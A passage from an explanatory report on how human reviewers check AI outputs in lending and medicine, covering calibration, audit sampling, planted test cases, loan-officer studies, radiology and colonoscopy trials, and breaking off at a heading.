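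One reason may be that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a Google DeepMind study, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that do not reason step by step before answering, the ratings had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness. The probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, but many commercial services don't give customers access to them.

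Training can reduce calibration error. *GLiDE* (2026) presents a small decision model with an expected calibration error of 2.0%, although the error was 7.5% on knowledge questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, so a bank will usually have to test calibration itself.

For documents, a bank can do better with a score built from evidence outside the model than with the model's own signals. Jin and colleagues combine the legibility of the print, the position of the value on the page, checks such as whether net plus tax equals gross, and whether a second model reads the same value. Their combined score had an AUROC above 0.9, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' own signals. With errors limited to 10% of accepted values, the software could accept 49% to 72% of values automatically using the combined score,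 but at most 7% using the models' own signals. However, 10% is a loose limit for income figures, and at 5% the combined score cleared only 28% of values on real invoices.

Asking the same model several times helps much less. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), which also used invoices, found an AUROC of 0.74 for agreement between five readings, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.93 for a combined score. Jin and colleagues explain that models often repeat the same misreading. For example, a model could read the caterer's deposit of $4,250 as $2,450 all five times.

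### Sampling the cases nobody reviews

Of the invented lender's 8,500 unreviewed outputs, 240 are wrong, but the lender has no way of knowing this without checking some. If it checks a random 5%, or 425 cases, it should find about 12 errors, a rate of 2.8%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.028 × 0.972 ÷ 425) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The true rate is therefore probably between about 1.2% and 4.4%, or 106 to 374 errors among the 8,500. Even if the lender knew that the queue held exactly 360 errors, the queue's capture rate could be anywhere from 49% to 77%.

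The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases, or 1,700 cases and 340 hours, which is more than the whole queue. The lender could instead combine four monthly samples, provided that its model and applicants stay much the same over that time, but it would then be slow to notice a change. If unseen errors rose by half, from 240 to 360 a month, the expected count in the monthly sample would rise from 12 to 18, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size between two months.

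Sampling separately from each score band can help a little if the lender does it in the right proportions. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 200 out of 8,000 exam answers by GPT-5.5, of which 80.5% were right. The accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each confidence band, and by 2.5 points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, which is better than taking equal numbers from each band.

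These calculations assume that whoever checks the sample is always right. At their usual rates, the lender's officers would find only 7 of the 12 errors and wrongly reject about 21 of the 413 right outputs. The lender would conclude that 6.55% of unreviewed outputs were wrong, more than twice the true rate. Choi and colleagues use a formula to correct for an AI judge's mistakes, and it works for human checkers too. The lender subtracts the rate of false alarms, 5%, and divides by the difference between the correction rate and the false alarm rate:

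(6.55% − 5%) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 2.8%.

The division also increases the margin of error, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. The sample therefore needs more careful review than the queue gets, for example by two officers working separately, with a third to settle their disagreements. This at least doubles the 85 hours.

### Dividing the hours by the cases

At 12 minutes a case, the queue of 1,500 cases needs 300 hours of review a month. Suppose the lender has two officers who can each spend 120 hours a month on review. If they still close every case, the average time falls to 9.6 minutes, even if nobody tells them to shorten their reviews. If they also check the random sample once, it falls to 7.5 minutes.

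The officers could instead keep to 12 minutes per case and close 1,200 cases. The lender would then have to let the other 300 outputs take effect unreviewed, because the backlog would otherwise grow by 300 a month and Regulation B gives a lender only 30 days to notify an applicant. If those 300 were average cases from the queue, the officers would correct 173 errors among the 1,200 they reviewed and overturn 46 correct outputs, a net gain of 127 compared with 159 for the full queue.

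Hurrying through all 1,500 cases beats this only if the officers still correct more than about 51% of the errors and overturn no more correct outputs than before. If the lender instead releases the 300 cases with the highest scores, which are less likely to be wrong, hurried review would have to correct an even larger share of the errors. To choose, the lender has to know how the correction rate changes when reviewers have less time.

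### Measuring the reviewers

The lender can measure how often officers correct errors most directly by planting cases with known answers in the queue, such as the caterer's file with its misread deposit. Some planted outputs should be right so that the lender can also measure how often officers overturn right outputs. If every planted output were wrong, the officers might learn that a planted file always contains an error. Reviewing 25 wrong and 25 right outputs a month takes 10 hours. If the officers correct 15 of the 25 errors, the correction rate is 60%, give or take 19 points. After four months at that rate, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, which is still too wide to rank individual officers.

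Planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, or the result will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Errors found in the random sample are a good source of material for them. The lender's software must keep planted files from triggering letters to applicants.

Planted cases test only the kinds of error that the lender already knows about. A blind second review, in which another officer decides the same file without seeing the model's output or the first officer's answer, can find others. The reviewers agreed with the model in 1,227 cases and missed an error in 144 of them, so a second review of 100 such cases should include about 12 missed errors. The lender should also check overrides, because 57 of the 273, or about one in five, replaced a correct output.

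When two officers disagree, either may be wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI clinical decisions, measured how much clinicians agree by having all ten annotators rate the same 50 errors in a pilot. A senior reviewer also rechecked a random 10% of items. If a lender's experienced officers often disagree on the same files, the lender should clarify its lending policy before it blames anyone for missing errors.

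*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A lender could then count how often the model's output changes an officer's mind and check whether the change is for the better. Recording a judgement first makes each review longer, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases.

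Measuring time per case can reveal reviews as short as those under PxDx, but comparing the time officers spent on planted errors they caught with the time they spent on ones they missed is more useful. If they spent ten minutes on the errors they caught and two on the ones they missed, more time would probably help. If the times are similar, the problem may be the evidence shown on the screen.

Pay can discourage overrides, as extra work does. An officer whose bonus depends on cases closed per day loses money with each override, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm an officer's career where an organisation measures throughput.

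The override rate is the simplest figure to collect, but a low rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are careless. If the lender's rate falls from 18% to 6% after an update, so that officers override 90 of 1,500 outputs, either explanation is possible.

| | The model improved | The reviewers stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the queue | 27 | 360 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 72 |
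| Right outputs overturned | 74 | 18 |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Errors left after review | 85 | 306 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair for a queue of 1,500 cases in which a quarter are wrong, but not for an officer who checked 20 cases from the unreviewed group, since there is a 56% chance that all 20 are right. A high override rate does not prove good review either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates and recording the reasons for rejecting outputs.

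By planting cases with known errors, the lender could tell within a month which of the two explanations in the table is right. Of 25 planted errors, careful reviewers would correct about 15 and careless ones about 5. If the reviewers were careless, the lender would need to find out why. If the model had improved, the lender should lower the threshold, because review is now raising the number of errors in the queue from 27 to 85.

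## Preparing credit reviewers to correct the model

Studies of real lenders suggest that officers improve on a model mostly when they have information it lacks, and that their screens, workload and pay affect whether they use that information. Helping the invented lender's officers use such information is therefore a more specific goal than telling them to be more suspicious, which would not necessarily reduce the lender's errors.

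### Where officers know more than the model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly chosen loan officer then talks online with the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

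Chen and colleagues compared each loan's actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' loans earned CNY 13,153 on average, against an estimated CNY 12,109 on the AI's terms, but the officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was on loans with a given feature than on loans without it, as a percentage of the amount lent. On a loan of CNY 100,000, a difference of −0.70 points costs the company CNY 700.

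| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Family members support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer's comments are unusually long | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discusses the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
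| Officer approved it at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Application came from a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

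The rows with gains involve soft information, which is hard to record in a database, such as one officer's note that a borrower's son might help to repay. Hometown ties and pressure to keep up with colleagues are agency problems, in which an officer's own interests conflict with the company's. Peak hours and holidays are proxies for fatigue.

Chen and colleagues treat two other features, loans from other lenders and requests for data the AI had already processed, as signs of algorithm aversion. These measures are indirect, since an officer who asks for financial statements the model has already used may distrust it for no good reason or may have noticed a figure that looks wrong.

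Miao Liu, discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objected to its estimate of the profit loans would have made on the AI's terms. The estimate assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's. Officers lent on average 27% more than the AI recommended, and for longer. If a loan defaulted because it was too large, the estimate leaves out the officer's mistake. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that officers beat the model. The differences between types of loan are more informative, although Liu warns that the same problem may distort them. The company may not keep data on applicants it rejects, so the sample cannot show how often officers wrongly refused people.

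An older randomised experiment, reported in Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine + Man* (2019), found a similar pattern among 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Half received a slider that let them adjust the credit line a model recommended for each customer. Their credit risk improved more than the other firms', but only among customers with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Where suppliers competed for the same customers, firms with the slider took on worse risks, although their later sales grew more.

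In German consumer lending, staff step in when an applicant's situation does not fit the form. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) held a roundtable with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' systems show staff a green light to approve, a red light to refuse, or a yellow light for an unclear case that a risk analyst must decide. One bank adviser described a customer who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system counted him as having no income. The interviews do not show how often staff are right.

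### Where officers have only the model's data

Officers who see only the model's own data have less to add. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human and machine underwriting on 140,000 car loan applications, randomly assigned to one or the other. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The difference came mainly from complex loans and loans with the most potential for agency problems.

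Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested how to present a model's advice to 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged 50 real applications with known outcomes and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The specialists saw a few key facts, while the model used the full application. Depending on the round, they saw no advice from the model, its risk score (estimated chance of repayment, from 0 to 100), or only whether that score was above a cut-off.

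| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Risk score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 30 | 69% |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 50 | 74% |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 70 | 67% |

The cut-off at 50 worked best because the specialists gave the model too little weight. They might ignore a score of 55, but with the cut-off they saw the same "yes" for 55 as for 95. The improvement came mainly from approving people who went on to repay and whom the specialists might otherwise have refused. The cut-off also saved about three seconds a case. But the model alone would have been right 82% of the time, 8 points more than the specialists achieved with the best screen.

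Dreyfuss and Hoong add that, in earlier research, training people to avoid biases seldom worked unless it was very extensive. A lender may therefore achieve more by changing the reviewers' screen than by running a short course on automation bias.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers at a large German savings bank did about as well as a model at advising whether the bank's customers should invest in certain personal loans. Each banker judged ten loans from the same seven facts the model used, then saw its risk rating and judged them again. Their final advice was 3 points less accurate than the model's, but with so few bankers the difference may be due to chance.

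Yang and colleagues then gave the advice to 130 customers. Where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time if told that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time if told that it came from the AI alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, not their belief in its accuracy. A refused applicant who reads that "a credit officer reviewed your case" might likewise be less inclined to challenge a mistake, although the experiment did not test refusals.

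One study suggests that human reviewers can sometimes add to an algorithm's predictions even when they have the same data. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for human verification. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared them with borrowers who had identical credit profiles and found that the reviewers raised interest rates. The size of the increase helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that people process the same information differently, but a reviewer who verifies an applicant's details may also learn something that was not in the algorithm's data.

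### What the officer should see

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. When the algorithm contradicted itself, evaluators disagreed with it at the right times.

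In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that evaluators who saw the rationale did not override much more often, but chose better cases to override. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Lu did not say how large these changes were. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators beat the AI only when they had both extensive information and the AI's explanations. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the short version of an application had 12 items, such as income and home ownership, and the long version added 60 more, including shopping habits and phone use. With the long version, 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone, 5.2% when the AI decided alone,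 and 3.1% when people decided with the AI's explanations. A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so these figures do not show how many good applicants each method refused.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Hoong, whose specialists did better with less information about the model's view. But those specialists had nothing in their files that could show the model was wrong, whereas a credit officer who can open a bank statement may find evidence of an error.

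If the officer reviewing the caterer's application sees only "refuse", he has no reason to doubt it. If the screen also lists the model's main factors as "monthly deposits: $2,450" and "annual turnover: $51,000", he can see that 12 months of deposits come to $29,400, not $51,000. A link to the statement then lets him find the correct monthly figure of $4,250.

A lender could therefore show a plain recommendation to approve or refuse, the main factors with their values, and a link to the source of each value. None of these studies tested that combination, so the lender should try it on planted cases first. In Colorado, the lender should not show the recommendation alone, because the state's new law requires the reviewer to understand the main factors behind the output.

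The recommendation also needs the right cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong used 50 because their experiment treated a bad loan and a missed good one as equally costly. If the officer knows nothing beyond the model's estimate, approving pays when the chance of repayment exceeds

cost of a bad loan ÷ (cost of a bad loan + profit on a good loan).

If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,000, the cut-off is 5,000 ÷ 6,000, or 83%. A lender that copied the experiment's cut-off of 50 would recommend many loans on which it expects to lose money. The calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused.

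### Judging first and giving reasons

There is little evidence from lending that officers decide better if they judge a case before seeing the model's answer. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order at random and found no systematic difference, although specialists saw the model's answer first in only about 10% of cases, which could hide a small effect. In Yang and colleagues' study, all the bankers judged first, so there was no comparison group. A lender therefore has little reason to have officers judge first, except in the sample of cases it uses to measure the model's influence.

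If a lender asks officers for a judgement before showing them the model's, it should give them a reason to answer carefully, because otherwise they might enter anything just to see the model's answer. Yang and colleagues randomly drew two of each banker's recommendations, one made before the banker saw the model's rating and one made after, and paid €10 for each correct one.

The case for requiring written reasons is stronger. The Chinese company requires officers to explain every decision and record what they learned in the meeting. Longer comments were associated with better decisions, but officers probably write more when they have learned more, so a minimum length would mostly produce padding. It would be more useful to ask officers, "What do you know about this applicant that the model's factors leave out?" The lender should ask this for confirmations as well as overrides, so that overriding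 takes no more work than confirming. If the officer refuses the loan, the answer also helps the lender state the officer's reasons in the notice that American law requires.

Officers also need time to investigate. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers use striking figures as "red flags" to decide where to look for soft information. The caterer's officer could call her about the low deposits. If the invented lender's officers made a 20-minute call in one case out of five, 300 calls a month would add 100 hours to the 300 that the queue already takes. The lender would have to hire another officer or send fewer cases to review.

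### Pay and workload

The Chinese company displayed each officer's approvals live on a large screen. Until July 2024, it did not explicitly consider loan quality when evaluating officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues found that officers then gained more from soft information, while hometown ties and remote areas no longer had a significant effect. But officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, and the losses linked to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. The company also separated its loan department from its sales staff around that time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

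Paying officers for a low default rate also rewards them for refusing people who would have repaid. Suppose an officer approves 60 loans and three default, a rate of 5%. If she had refused the ten most doubtful applicants, one of whom defaulted, her rate would have been 4%, but nine people who repaid would have had no loan. Nobody would have noticed, because a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

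A lender can avoid this by paying officers for right answers on planted cases, with wrongful refusals also counting against them. It could base the payment on a few of these cases drawn at random each month, as Yang and colleagues did, which would give officers a reason to take care over every case at little cost. It should also take down any live ranking of approvals and spread cases over the day. In the Chinese data, fatigue did less damage than pressure to keep up with colleagues, but scheduling is easier to change than pay.

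### Who may override, and in which direction

Reviewers can override the model by approving an applicant it would refuse or by refusing one it would approve. The evidence is better for overriding refusals. In *The Power of Disagreement*, the gain came largely from reversing wrongful refusals. At the Chinese company, officers had made 61% of the loans in the sample against the AI's recommendation. These loans were less profitable than those that both the AI and the officer approved, but Liu's objection makes it hard to tell whether the officers were wrong to make them.

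There is less evidence on officers who refuse applicants the model would approve. LendingClub's reviewers raised prices for borrowers who did turn out to be riskier, but they did so after verification. One of the German advisers described colleagues who turned down a customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted, which is weak evidence about that customer.

A lender could let an officer approve a loan against the model's recommendation up to a fixed amount, if the officer names a fact about the applicant that justifies it. Above that amount, a second officer should have to agree, because the lender bears most of the loss if the approval is a mistake. A second officer should also have to agree to any refusal against the model's recommendation, because the applicant bears much of the harm and the lender will never learn whether the refusal was a mistake.

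Officers should also hand over any case in which they know the applicant. Random assignment is not enough, since at the Chinese company 5% of loans still went to borrowers from the officer's hometown. Too many overrides can do harm, but the lender should not cap them, because a cap would block good corrections along with bad ones, as naviHealth's reported 1% target could have done.

### Limits for consumer credit and generated text

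Much of the evidence that officers add value comes from small-business lending in China, where they meet applicants and can ask about family support. An officer who decides on a €2,000 consumer loan from a form learns less about the applicant, so the results of Jansen and colleagues and of Dreyfuss and Hoong may apply better to such loans. The Chinese company also recovers most of the money it lends, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and the company may shame borrowers into paying by contacting their relatives or business associates. A mistaken approval could cost a lender elsewhere much more.

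Some of the information that helped may also be unsuitable for consumer credit. The GDPR limits lenders to the data they need, which makes it hard to justify collecting data on an applicant's shopping or movements. Giving weight to referrals or family money could disadvantage people who have neither. In the microloan experiment, the officers reduced a gender bias that the AI had introduced by relying on online gaming when they reconsidered their decisions. A lender should not count on this, since the professionals in the experiments that the EDPS cites followed biased and fair recommendations alike.

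The models in these studies predicted repayment from data in fixed fields, and the banks in the German study used simple rules. A language model that summarises a loan file can make other kinds of mistakes. It could misread the caterer's deposit and then describe a struggling business in a way that is consistent with the wrong figure. Reviewers would then not see the kind of contradiction that helped evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement*. The yes-or-no format may not help much. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite other researchers who found no benefit from simplified signals when online participants checked facts, a task closer to reviewing a generated summary than to predicting repayment.

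## Preparing clinicians to check AI results

A radiologist usually looks at the same image as the AI and knows little else about the patient, so radiologists rarely have the soft information that helped some credit officers. The hospital's main choice is how much human attention each image gets.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on that choice comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice. With AI, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored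 10. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image (Lund University).

The counts below come from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
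| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, which implies that about one mammogram in nine had a second reader. The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers would be at most 20% higher with AI. The plausible range was from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that target, but the 12% fall that newspapers reported could be due to chance.

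Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 might have been found at a later screening, or might never have harmed the women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers that doctors treated.

The method worked because the score placed most of the cancers in a small group of exams. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. The update therefore made the software better at identifying cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss.

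A wrong score also did limited damage, because a woman with cancer and a score of 4 still had one radiologist reading her mammogram. At the invented lender, nobody looks at a case above the threshold. The trial therefore does not justify leaving low-scoring images unread. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying that it "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks, and it used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That trial may show whether the results hold elsewhere.

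### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is the best-known warning about automation bias in radiology. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

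The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

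An AI that misses a cancer may be more dangerous than one that marks the wrong place, because readers can examine and dismiss a wrong mark but get no prompt to look at an unmarked cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Where it had marked a harmless area, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

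The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, including 14 missed cancers. In MASAI the AI also marked images, and radiologists still found more cancers overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. These findings are compatible if the marks draw radiologists' attention, which helps them find most cancers but makes them more likely to overlook the few that the software misses.

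### Doctors given faulty advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a mark that an AI tool puts on a scan by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis has to redo much of the diagnostic work.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still be misled by its mistakes in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic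 reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested on-screen accuracy information instead. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements from three other language models. Doctors who saw this information scored significantly higher than those who did not.

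A hospital that copies this design relies on AI to warn doctors about AI errors, so the warning fails wherever the models share a mistake. Half of the advice in the test was wrong, so there were many errors for the lights to flag. If only one answer in 30 were wrong, doctors would see mostly green lights and might stop reading the advice.

Wrong advice from people can also mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reader who sees the first reader's opinion can be misled in the same way.

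### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether using AI weakens clinicians' own skills, because doctors already track how often they find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Among colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

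Their explanation is that endoscopists come to rely on the software and search less carefully when it is off. But several other things changed at the same time:

- Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.
- Nobody recorded how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so the study cannot show whether they were hurrying.
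- The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to drift back towards the average.

Detection with the AI switched on was also 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI adds about 8 percentage points. If that is right, either the endoscopists had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in their comparison groups had also been using AI. However, a change in conditions would also lower detection both with and without AI.

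Some evidence supports their reading. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called the work hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial has since examined the question with a better design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in the table are not directly comparable.

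| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI on | Later, with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's unaided skill had changed significantly. AI helped only the inexperienced endoscopists, and only while it was on. The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the experienced group's results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Some inexperienced endoscopists also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

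Okumura and colleagues also found no loss of unaided skill, in more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at one centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. A letter reinterpreting the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas more often without the AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so the patients who had AI may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

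Based on these studies, a few months of AI use is unlikely to cause a large, general loss of skill. They provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start or use it for ten years.

### When the AI does better alone

The argument against giving clinicians the last word rests on trials in which they made the AI's answers worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with ordinary reference sources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4.

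Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases with a version of GPT-4 that listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critiqued both. The 70 doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% if they answered before consulting it, and 85% if they saw its answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted doctors. The better procedure closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the assisted doctors still did not measurably outperform the AI alone. Consulting the AI raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered them in 8%.

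Both trials used GPT-4, and newer models are much stronger. As AI improves, giving doctors the final decision becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. As with the invented lender's officers, a doctor's review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's own errors are rare enough. If the AI is right in 97 cases out of 100 and the doctor overturns 5% of its right answers, she adds about five errors and can correct at most three.

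There are still good reasons to keep a doctor reviewing AI results. The written cases gave doctors and AI the same facts, with the history and examination already complete. On a ward, the doctor gathers those facts and may know that one is missing or wrong. Some mistakes also do less harm than others, since a doctor who wrongly doubts an all-clear may only order another blood test.

An AI may also perform much worse in a particular hospital than its supplier reports. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Clinicians handling the alarms one at a time had not exposed the problem. Clinician review therefore cannot replace testing the system on the hospital's own patients.

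A hospital could use the evidence for each task to decide whether a clinician needs to check the AI's results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, a system that detects eye disease reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist checking its results. That is a reasonable basis for letting it work alone on that one task. For open-ended diagnosis, where no comparable evidence exists, a clinician should decide, and the hospital should record the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the patient's actual condition. If the AI proves right in most of the disagreements over several hundred cases, one doctor should no longer settle them alone.

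*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if both readers had cleared it. The AI could not remove a case from discussion, and people made every final decision. This arrangement detected cancer better than two radiologists alone.

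Insurers have less freedom, because under laws such as California's only a clinician may make certain denials, regardless of trial results. Doctors may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or rejecting a right one, and the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. A short note of why the doctor accepted or rejected the advice protects the doctor and gives the hospital a record to audit.

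### Who reads first

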